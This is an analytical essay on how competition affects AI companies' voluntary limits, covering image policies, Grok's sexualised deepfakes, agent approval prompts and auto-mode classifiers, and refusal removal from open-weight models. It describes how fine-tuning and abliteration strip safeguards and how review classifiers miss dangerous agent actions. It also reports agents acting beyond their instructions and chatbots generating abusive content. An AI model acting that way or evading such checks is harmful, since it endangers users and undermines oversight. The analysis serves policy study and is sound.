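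OpenAI later found a similar fault in its own data. For DALL·E 3 it relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the old filters had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which made the model less likely to draw women. The two competitors loosened the same kind of filter because each had found the same kind of mistake, although the order of events alone could make it look as if one had copied the other.

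### Public figures in ChatGPT

In March 2025 OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT and allowed it to depict public figures. Joanne Jang, by then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, on the blog reservoirsamples, that the company did not want to judge who was important enough to deserve special protection. It instead created an opt-out list that anyone could join. Public figures, previously off limits unless OpenAI decided otherwise, now had to object if they did not want to be depicted.

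Jang argued that companies notice the harm their products do but not the value that refusals destroy. A ban on joke pictures feels safe to the person who writes it, but it deprives many people of a little pleasure. Jang also gave examples of over-refusal. The model had declined to make a person in a picture heavier or to make someone's eyes look more Asian, which implied that being heavy or Asian was somehow offensive. OpenAI relaxed its ban on hate symbols for educational and cultural uses but chose stricter rules where minors were involved.

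Jang expected some people to say that OpenAI was lowering its safety standards, and rejected the charge. In the post, Jang credited "more precise technical levers" as well as the change in values. But OpenAI decided to let ChatGPT draw politicians because it had changed its mind about what to allow, and that decision did not depend on a better classifier. The engineering argument fits the examples about eyes and weight better than the one about public figures.

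xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had let users of its chatbot Grok make images of politicians since August 2024. The Decoder suggested that less restricted competitors such as xAI might be putting pressure on OpenAI. Jang does not mention rivals, but such silence is weak evidence. The February 2025 revision of the Model Spec, which endorsed intellectual freedom, is evidence for another cause. It loosened rules on text as well as images, so OpenAI was apparently changing its general approach. xAI's example probably made the decision easier, but the public record does not show that it was necessary.

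OpenAI still prohibited some images that Grok allowed. *System Card* (2026), published in April for a later OpenAI image model, lists sexual and political deepfakes (realistic fakes) of real people among the images that violate the company's policies. OpenAI tested the safeguards with prompts designed to produce forbidden images of all kinds. In the standard mode, the model made 3,112 images, of which 685 broke the rules. The safeguards caught 658 of those and missed 27, or 0.9% of all the images. In a second mode, in which the model reasons before it draws, the safeguards caught a smaller share of the forbidden images (87.5% compared with 96.1%), but the model made far fewer of them, so the share of all images that were forbidden and got through was about the same.

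### Grok's sexualised images of real people

xAI went much further with sexual content than OpenAI. In July 2025 it gave Grok a flirtatious animated companion called Ani, and in August it added a "spicy" setting for suggestive images and videos. Grok also answers requests in public on X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025 users began asking it to edit photos of real women and children to remove their clothes or put them in bikinis.

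*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok made and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. Social Media Today cites an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that users were at one stage generating 190 sexualised images a minute. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

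Musk at first defended users' right to generate whatever they liked within the law. On 9 January 2026 X limited image editing to paying users, but Futurism reported that they could still use it to undress people in images. Charging might have discouraged some abuse, because a payment helps to identify the user, but it also meant that X was selling the capability.

Governments responded quickly. A spokesman for the European Commission had already told reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal," and Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X, according to Fortune (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by 11 January, and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation the next day. X then announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Ofcom called this a "welcome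 development" on 15 January but kept investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

Social Media Today attributes the restrictions to the threat of regional bans, and the dates support this. Within a week, X went from charging for the feature to prohibiting this use of it for everyone, while officials in several countries were taking action. Some users and advertisers may also have complained or left, but competition cannot easily explain why X acted that week.

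The new limit worked only partly. Reuters could still get Grok to produce such images in early February. NBC News later found sexual deepfakes of celebrities, including at least one who had already complained publicly about such images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a WIRED investigation in June found Grok still hosting them, and that xAI removed the links WIRED had found.

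X could announce a restriction in a day, but enforcing it took staff, and the company could not build a team that quickly. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Vergnolle also found that X's three annual risk reports under European law did not mention Grok.

Official penalties have been slower still. Ofcom's investigation remained open in October 2026, when the regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission had not finished its own investigation by early December. From 2 December, the European Union's new ban on AI systems that make such images carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Euronews (2026). If regulators collect the fines,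 the ban raises L in the two-firm game for every company that sells in Europe, so a careful company has less reason to worry about losing customers to a careless one.

### Romantic chat at Meta

In August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document setting rules for its chatbots allowed them to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters also reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had scolded managers for being too cautious with chatbot companions and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

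If the account is accurate, a senior executive wanted weaker limits to make the product more attractive. This is much better evidence of commercial motives than a date or a press release. But it doesn't show that Meta was responding to a particular rival, since a company without competitors could also want weaker limits so that people spend more time with its chatbots. It also doesn't show that Zuckerberg asked for the passages about children.

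Publicity led Meta to reverse the rule within weeks. By the end of August, the company had said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. Customers had not left in large numbers, and no court had ruled against Meta over the document. But Meta had kept the rule until a reporter asked about it, so a similar rule that never leaks could last much longer.

### ChatGPT's adult mode

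OpenAI's adult mode is the best-documented case of a company that tried to drop a limit on sexual content, then stopped. OpenAI mentioned the idea in its February 2025 Model Spec. In August, a month after xAI launched Ani, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that he was proud the company had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. He said OpenAI could do things that would "really juice growth or revenue" but would conflict with its long-term goals.

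In October Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the age limit to that of R-rated films (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that OpenAI would lose customers because parents who doubted ChatGPT's age checks would stop their children from using it.

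Altman acknowledged that sexual features would bring in money and took pride in resisting them, then announced one two months later. Given the timing, competition from xAI and companion apps may well have contributed. But the idea predated Ani, and erotic writing for adults differs from an animated girlfriend, so his two statements conflict less than they first seem to. The announcement also fits the argument about respecting adults that OpenAI had been making all year.

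OpenAI planned to launch the mode in December 2025, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. In March it shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*.

One obstacle was technical. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and its engineers found it harder than expected to make them write it reliably. When they trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also described incest and bestiality, and the engineers struggled to filter this out. Allowing one kind of sexual content while blocking closely related kinds is much harder than just training a model to stop refusing.

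OpenAI also had to keep minors out. It planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour instead of checking identity documents, and in internal tests the system was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate applied to minors, the adult mode would admit one in ten users under 18. OpenAI could have required stronger evidence that a user was an adult, but this would have locked out more adults. Checking documents would be more accurate, but it would put off customers who care about privacy, and they presumably care most when the content is erotica.

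OpenAI's advisers worried that users would become unhealthily attached to ChatGPT. One warned that it could become a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. That same week, it listed these lawsuits among the main risks to its business in a document for investors. Some employees also doubted that erotica had anything to do with the company's mission of building AI that benefits humanity.

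Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". According to The Next Web, this may have been the decisive objection. In the two-firm game, the objection corresponds to a small customer gain and a large L. TechRadar's *‘This was never just about sex’* links the decision to a possible share sale. That link is a columnist's interpretation, but it fits the investors' question.

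The objections came at the same time, so it is impossible to say which would have been enough alone. The investors might have accepted the plan if there had been a reliable age check and no lawsuits. If the likely revenue had been large, OpenAI might have spent more on solving the technical problems. This is one of the few documented cases in which employees' objections helped preserve a restriction, but the employees had powerful allies.

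The adult mode had not returned by September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that it had no launch date and that the existing limits on erotica still applied. OpenAI had meanwhile become stricter with younger users. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that the teen version, which OpenAI began rolling out in August, uses no romantic language with anyone it detects as under 18. OpenAI has not ruled out an adult mode, but it said it would first carry out long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. Better age checks would remove one of the main objections.

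### How often rivals followed

The table sets each change beside what rivals had done before it.

| Limit | Rival's earlier move | Company's response | Did the limit come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2: sharing realistic faces | None of similar quality open to the public | Allowed invented faces in June 2022, with new safeguards | No |
| DALL·E 2: editing photos of faces | Stable Diffusion released four weeks earlier | Allowed it in September 2022 | No sign that it did |
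| Stable Diffusion 2.0: no sexual images in training data | None; users complained | Made the filter more accurate in version 2.1 | Main limit stayed in place |
| ChatGPT: images of public figures | Grok allowed them from August 2024 | Allowed them in March 2025, with an opt-out | No, but sexual and political deepfakes are banned |
| Grok: sexualised edits of real people | None; xAI was the permissive firm | Restricted them in January 2026 | Yes, with many failures |
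| Meta: romantic chat with minors | No particular rival known | Removed the permission in August 2025 | Yes |
| ChatGPT: erotica for adults | xAI launched Ani in July 2025 | Announced it in October 2025, shelved it in March 2026 | OpenAI never lifted it |

In three of the seven cases, OpenAI loosened a limit, or said it would, after a rival had offered something similar. Only two of those changes reached users, and both concerned ordinary pictures of people. For sexual content, OpenAI either kept its limit or abandoned its plan to drop it. This fits the view that restrictions last when they protect the seller. A satirical picture of a politician rarely leads to a lawsuit, whereas sexual material involving minors or people who did not consent can bring lawsuits, investigations and bans.

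Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and these seven aren't a random sample. Journalists write about scandals and reversals, so the table would probably omit a company that quietly copied a rival's looser rule without bad consequences. OpenAI also accounts for four of the rows. If its managers are unusually sensitive to publicity, or were unusually worried about investors in 2026, other companies might have gone ahead with an adult mode.

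Smaller, less scrutinised firms already supply a market for AI-generated adult content, according to The Next Web. This is what the two-firm game predicts when a start-up has less to lose than an established company. Such firms still face pressure, as Civitai did from payment processors and Character.AI did from injured users' families. Customers can also react angrily when a company removes erotic role-play, as Replika's did. But a large company can keep its limit for years while small ones sell what it withholds.

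A large permissive seller can also cause a lot of harm even if no other company copies it. Tools for undressing people in photographs existed long before Grok, but Grok put one inside a social network where victims and their acquaintances already had accounts. Genevieve Oh, an independent analyst of deepfakes, told NBC News that even after X's January restrictions, Grok was probably the world's largest generator of non-consensual synthetic nudity. OpenAI's stricter rules did not protect the people in those pictures, because anyone who wanted to make one could use Grok instead.

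## Limits on conversation length, tools and independent action

Companies also limit AI products by capping conversation length, blocking web search, or requiring the product to ask before it acts. Customers run into these limits during ordinary work, so dropping one could attract more customers than allowing erotica would, and embarrass the company less.

### Bing Chat's turn limits

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot based on an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, and opened it to a limited group of testers. Some long conversations soon went wrong. In the best-known one, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* attributed these problems to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model or lead it to copy the user's tone.

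On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns (a question and its answer) and each user to 50 turns a day. The vast majority of testers found what they wanted within five turns, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, but many still complained. Four days later the company raised both limits slightly and said it intended to bring back longer chats, according to *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*. Huculak (2023), in *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) record most of the later increases.

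| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

The first cap was a third of the length at which Microsoft had seen trouble, so the increases up to 14 March mostly used up a safety margin. The later increase to 20 turns exceeded that length. By then, either the chatbot handled long conversations better or Microsoft was willing to accept more strange conversations. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience" for the 8 March increase, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). Outsiders could not easily check that progress.

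Six of the eight increases came before Google opened its rival chatbot, Bard, on 21 March, so Bard's launch did not trigger them. ChatGPT, which was available throughout and had no five-turn limit, may have put steady pressure on Microsoft, but this would be hard to detect from the dates of the increases. The best evidence of market pressure is Microsoft's statement that users wanted longer chats.

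Microsoft introduced the conversation limit in response to disturbing answers, but in September 2023 another of its executives, Mikhail Parakhin, described it as mainly a way to slow down bots and wrote that "nobody hits 30", according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023). Microsoft dropped the daily cap for free users in January 2024, as MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024) reported. In April it removed both caps for paying business customers, a subscription benefit it announced alongside priority access to a newer model (Microsoft, 2024).

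### From answering to acting

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot could not search the internet, perhaps only because the company had not yet built a search tool. Customers soon wanted chatbots to do more. During Bing Chat's first week, testers asked Microsoft to let it book flights and send email. OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT in March 2023. In May, Microsoft (2023) announced a similar plan to let outside developers build on Bing so that it could help people complete tasks.

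OpenAI gave ChatGPT subscribers web browsing in May 2023, three months after Bing Chat appeared, while Anthropic did not add web search to Claude until March 2025. But Anthropic was the first of the two to release a riskier capability, computer use, in which a model looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Anthropic released it in October 2024, and OpenAI followed in January 2025. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. OpenAI released a similar tool in April and Google in June.

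In these cases a rival's launch came first, usually by two to four months. That is probably too short to design such a product from scratch, so the rival may have affected the launch date more than the decision to launch. The order also did not depend on which company was most cautious in general, since Anthropic was two years late with web search but early with agents. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

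### Why approval prompts wear away

A coding agent can delete a file or publish a password in seconds, so sellers at first made their agents stop and ask for permission. By default, Claude Code showed the user each command it was about to run and waited for approval. These prompts are a voluntary restriction, because the agent could run without them.

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they push back when a question seems worth reading. However, a quarter of interactive sessions started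 with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, since most testers approved the command even early in a session. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own code.

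People did much better in the experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. The prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had reason to stay alert. In real coding, the commands are technical and dangerous ones are rare.

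Yan let another group set rules in advance that allowed each kind of action, required the assistant to ask first, or forbade it. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Customers may like being asked even when it gives them little protection.

Software practitioners report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 of them about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

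*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt had not given them enough information to judge the action. For example, a prompt may show a routine command to run a script without showing what the script will do, so reading it carefully doesn't always help.

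Experienced users of Claude Code seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study from February 2026 in which new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users.

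Human checks on agents create commercial pressure to remove them. As Gwern points out, a check causes proportionally more delay as the AI gets faster, which matters for an agent that could otherwise work overnight. A programmer who tries two agents will notice the interruptions within minutes but may never learn about an accident that an approval prompt prevented. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes, although the most enthusiastic users may also be the most likely to choose auto mode.

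### Automatic review of risky actions

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, in which an AI classifier takes over most of the user's approvals. Claude Code can read files and edit the current project without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, which makes a quick first decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, this second step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

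OpenAI released a similar feature for its coding agent, Codex, in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage an agent can do, and needed no approval. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and asked the user in the other three, so there were three prompts instead of 720.

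OpenAI launched about a month after Anthropic, but it tested its reviewer on internal traffic from March, so it had probably begun work before there was a finished rival product to copy. Trębacz and colleagues also give a reason unrelated to competition, which is that frustrated users were giving Codex full access or writing rules that let it run almost anything. Both companies had the same problem, and better models let them solve it the same way. Competition may matter more from now on, because a product that went back to asking 720 times would be visibly slower.

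Auto mode was optional at first. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and stopped charging those users for the extra computing. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Manual approval was still the starting mode for non-interactive sessions and for a configuration for American health-privacy rules.

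### Whether the new limit is better

Anthropic first assessed auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for people who carefully checked every action. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases of Claude attempting something dangerous beyond its instructions, and the classifier let 17% of them through. At that rate, a person would have to catch more than 83% of such actions to be safer with prompts. Yan's participants caught about 60% under unusually good conditions.

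The 17% figure comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The rate also depends on the kind of action. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found far more misses than Anthropic had reported.

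An agent that stops less often also does more. If people miss 86% of dangerous actions and the classifier misses 11% to 17%, the classifier reduces total harm only if the agent attempts fewer than about five to eight times as many dangerous actions as before. A programmer who uses auto mode for the same work is well below that limit, but one who now runs several agents all night is closer to it.

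Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with its experiment but harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often harm occurs overall. People may also choose manual approval for riskier work.

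For most users, automatic review looks like a better limit than the one it replaced, because so few used the prompts to stop anything. A careful minority may lose protection if they accept the new default. They can switch back, but *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often leave users with two poor options: answering many prompts or trusting an AI reviewer they have little control over. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and OpenAI kept sending users the prompts that ask whether Codex may operate an app on their computer.

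The sellers have also begun to compete on the safeguard. Anthropic commissioned a test of attempts to hijack coding agents through material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with Codex's reviewer. The result is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models even without it. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. The developer Willison (2026) wanted "more independent confirmation". Still, Anthropic evidently expected programmers to care how well coding agents resist hijacking.

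Customers have good reason to care about accidents, because they are usually the first to suffer when a coding agent deletes a database or leaks a password. In Tsoy's model of travel agencies, businesses likewise paid for safer AI because accidents cost them money. Competition removed the interruption that customers disliked, but they still wanted protection from accidents.

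## Does removal from open-weight models defeat the sellers' restrictions?

Most of the restrictions described so far apply to models that run on the seller's own computers. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can download and alter the model, and the company will probably never find out. Some people conclude that restrictions on closed models are pointless, because anyone who runs into one can use an altered open model instead. Whether they are right depends on how fully outsiders can remove an open model's restrictions and how far the best open models trail the closed ones.

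### Why refusals are cheap to remove

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so a little more training can undo it for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to build. O'Brien and colleagues cite 2023 research by Qi and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on harmless material can also undo safeguards. They saw the same effect when they trained protected models on Wikipedia articles, where one type of protection, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject, quickly stopped working. A law firm that adapts an open model to its own documents may therefore weaken the model's safeguards without meaning to.

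OpenAI used an extra round of training to remove the refusals from gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while the model kept its ability to answer hard science questions. On written questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it refused to answer. A version that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. Part of that increase came from extra training in biology, so it is only a rough indication of how much ability the refusals had concealed.

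Developers have not clearly got better at preventing the removal of restrictions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer open models and found that refusals were not always harder to remove from the newer ones.

Removing refusals has side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) asked models from two families to bet on markets. Given the same evidence, the versions without refusals bet on a rise 7.4 to 12.2 percentage points more often than the originals and used fewer words that express doubt. No version did better than a coin flip, so the models had no skill at this task to lose, but someone who used an altered model for advice might get more optimistic answers. This would matter little to an attacker who wants working code and can test whether it runs.

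### Uncensored copies

Once one person removes a model's refusals and publishes the altered copy, anyone can download it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 "uncensored" models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as breaking its content policy.

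These models averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. The number of users must be far smaller, because one person may try many models and software often downloads the same model repeatedly. Downloads were also concentrated in a few models. The ten most popular had at least 2.6 million each, which together made up at least 14% of the total.

A later count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), found 12,360 Hugging Face pages linked to the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 held original uncensored models and 8,164 held compressed copies, which need less memory and so run on cheaper computers. Because there were more than two compressed copies for every original, deleting an original would often leave the model in circulation. The two studies searched in different ways, so their totals don't show whether growth has slowed.

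The later study also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that build in, recommend or default to an uncensored model, so some people may use one without looking for it. None of these figures separates criminals from hobbyists who want a chatbot that will write violent fiction.

### A company that sells the removal

Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, sells access to models that it has already altered. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 Abliteration launched a version of an open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, that lacks many of the usual safeguards. Abliteration advertises it for offensive cybersecurity and for testing AI agents, work that it says other models refuse. Wright thinks the product is aimed at developers annoyed by false positives, especially those who complained about Claude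 Fable 5.

In the two-firm game, these developers are part of the customer gain. A start-up can compete for them cheaply because Z.ai has already paid to build the model. The more harmless work a closed seller refuses as a safety margin, the more it leaves for a company like Abliteration.

Abliteration also keeps some limits. Its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they cannot make images or video. Those two subjects are among the most likely to get a seller prosecuted or sued. So even a company that advertises an AI that "doesn't say no" keeps restrictions that protect the company. But they apply only to Abliteration's customers and don't stop anyone from downloading GLM-5.3 and altering it themselves.

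Abliteration promises on its website that the original model's reasoning and coding abilities carry over "unchanged". The market-betting experiment is a reason to suspect that something else does change, although it tested other models.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it alarming that US companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. His worry has some basis. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000, before users had received the update.

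But removing refusals may add less to an open model's hacking ability than advertised, because some open models rarely refuse such work in the first place. Government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3's safeguards did not stop it from writing attack code or attacking a simulated network. The released version of OpenAI's gpt-oss also never refused in the company's own hacking tests.

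### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning the dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by filtering weapons-related biology out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text.

They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous biology. The usual version of the test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868.

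The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as models with the best existing protections. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had quickly undone one of those protections, did not teach the filtered models anything about the filtered-out subject.

The resistance was modest in absolute terms. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could easily run thousands. They expect good training text to be scarcer than computing power. The text they used in the attacks came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on its data and tests, even though it dealt only with harmless substitutes for weapons information. Text about real weapons would presumably be harder to get.

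Filtering alone did not stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt, but filtering combined with the scrambling technique did. No defence stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage containing the answer, though an attacker who already has that passage needs the model less. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised their test scores.

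Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but it works poorly for behaviour such as writing abusive text, which a model can produce without any special facts. An open-weight developer can therefore keep a model from learning much virology, but has no comparable way to stop people from turning it into an abusive chatbot.

The method might also suit companies that sell closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without the sensitive material and let trusted users connect the model to a database containing it. Under this form of trusted access, an outsider would gain very little from a jailbreak, because the public model would not have been trained on the material.

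### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI simulated an attack by a skilled adversary with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It removed the model's refusals, then used its own best training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this kind of testing because testing the unaltered model cannot show the worst harm an open release might cause.

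In biology, the altered model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own tests. On four outside tests, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese open model, with web browsing. In hacking, the extra training barely helped. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI estimated that solving 75% of its professional-level hacking puzzles would take 367 attempts at each. The models failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools.

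OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach "High" capability in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI then released the original model.

OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, but it did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training as gpt-oss. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

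Filtering played little part in the result. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, yet the model's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. Halving a dataset doesn't remove the subject, because a model can still learn most of the material from the half that remains. gpt-oss was acceptable to release mainly because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, and that kind of safety disappears as models improve. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may eventually reach the "High" level.

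By July 2026, an open model, Kimi K3, had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the network had no active defenders. In a different test, gpt-oss could not complete an attack of this kind.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot faced this problem when it built K3's successor, according to the company's account, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with more training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the mid-stage training data and to security exercises in the final stage. It removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

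Moonshot tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. The cuts lowered its success rate from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate, but it still performed far better than K3.

The biology filtering experiment suggests one reason the cuts had a limited effect. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming much more than weapons biology overlaps with the rest of science. A model that is good at finding mistakes in a program is partway to exploiting them. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, almost level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%), and Moonshot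 was unlikely to give up that coding ability.

Moonshot said it did not want an open model to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking. It placed K3.1 Pro behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and argued that open models also help defenders check old code. But Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. An attacker could use that model instead. On this measure, the cuts withheld at most 4.8 points of new ability, the difference between 85.7% and 90.5%.

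A developer can use such comparisons to justify almost any release, since each new model adds only a little to the last. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could still make open models very dangerous. The same objection applies to the marginal-risk clauses in some companies' safety frameworks.

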